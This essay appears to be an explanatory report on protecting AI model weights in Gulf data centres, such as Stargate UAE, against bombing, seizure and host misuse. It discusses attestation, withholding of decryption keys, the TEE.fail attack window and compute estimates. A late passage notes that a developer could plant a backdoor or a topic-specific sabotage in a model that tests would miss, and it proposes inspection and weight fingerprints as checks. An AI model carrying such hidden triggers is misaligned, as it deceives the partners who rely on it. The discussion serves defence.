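Iran was the main physical danger to Gulf data centres in 2026. Its attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video with a map. The UAE now plans to spread the rest of the campus over several sites, and is considering underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, mountain caves. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned.

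Bombing a data centre destroys computing capacity but doesn't expose the model's weights, because a chip's memory loses its contents soon after the power fails and the copies on disk are encrypted. A broken centrifuge rotor, by contrast, can still be analysed to learn what it was made of. Spreading the campus out makes it harder to destroy but creates more buildings to guard, each perhaps with its own copy of the model. During an evacuation, foreign staff may have to leave machines running with the host's soldiers guarding them.

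If the host itself seized the building, the technology holder could withhold the decryption keys. A server that restarts has to attest again before it can decrypt the weights, so it could not run the protected model without the holder's permission. On servers that are already running, the approved software could require new permission every day and erase the weights from memory if none came. This is safer than relying on a shut-off command, which the host could block by cutting the network cable.

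The period between permissions is hard to choose. If it is one day, a damaged undersea cable could shut down a hospital's AI service by the next morning, but a week would give a hostile host that long alone with machines that hold the decrypted weights. Even a day might be too long, since the TEE.fail attack took three minutes and the weights could be copied out in two hours over a fast connection. A partner also has to consider that the supplier could withhold permission during an unrelated dispute. A host would have the same objection to centrifuges that foreigners can disable.

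If the keys were withheld, the host would lose the protected model but keep a working data centre, in which it could run open-weight models or train its own. If it seized the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and used the chips as efficiently as developers usually do, at 400 trillion useful operations a second for each H100 equivalent, the site would perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate it could repeat the training of GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in a little over two days, though the host would still need the training methods.

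The UAE would have a lot to lose from such a seizure. In return for chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, where the American government could freeze its assets. It would also need new chips every few years. These are better protections than anything inside the servers, but they would be less effective against a government that had already decided to break with the United States.

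### How a partner could check a hidden model

Attestation can also help the partner. The chips can report a fingerprint of the weights, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if even one weight is altered. The partner's experts can record the fingerprint of the version they tested, then request a new report from the servers each day. A different number would show that the technology holder had replaced the model. This would solve a problem with ordinary hosted access, where a customer may not notice that a weaker model is answering.

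*PAL*M* (2026) proposes to go further by using protected hardware to certify particular properties of a model. A partner might then obtain proof that a model had achieved a certain score on an agreed test, without taking the technology holder's word for it. Like most such schemes, it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. That is less of a drawback here, because the partner has the machines in its own building and is the one asking for the proof. The partner must still trust Nvidia, Intel or AMD to sign honestly, and all three are American companies subject to the same government as the likely technology holder.

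A fingerprint proves that the model is the one the partner tested, but the tests may have missed something. A developer could train a model to give worse advice on one subject, or to behave differently when a certain phrase appears, and ordinary questions might never reveal this. The partner could ask for an inspector, trusted by both sides, to examine the weights on the technology holder's premises and confirm the fingerprint. Each update would need a new examination, and until it was done the partner would have to keep running the old model or trust the new one unchecked.

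Even without any inspection, the partner can control the cable that carries data out of the protected servers. It can't read the encrypted traffic, but it can measure its volume. Renewing permission takes only a few thousand bytes, so if the servers start sending gigabytes to the technology holder, the partner knows that its questions may be going abroad and can disconnect the servers.
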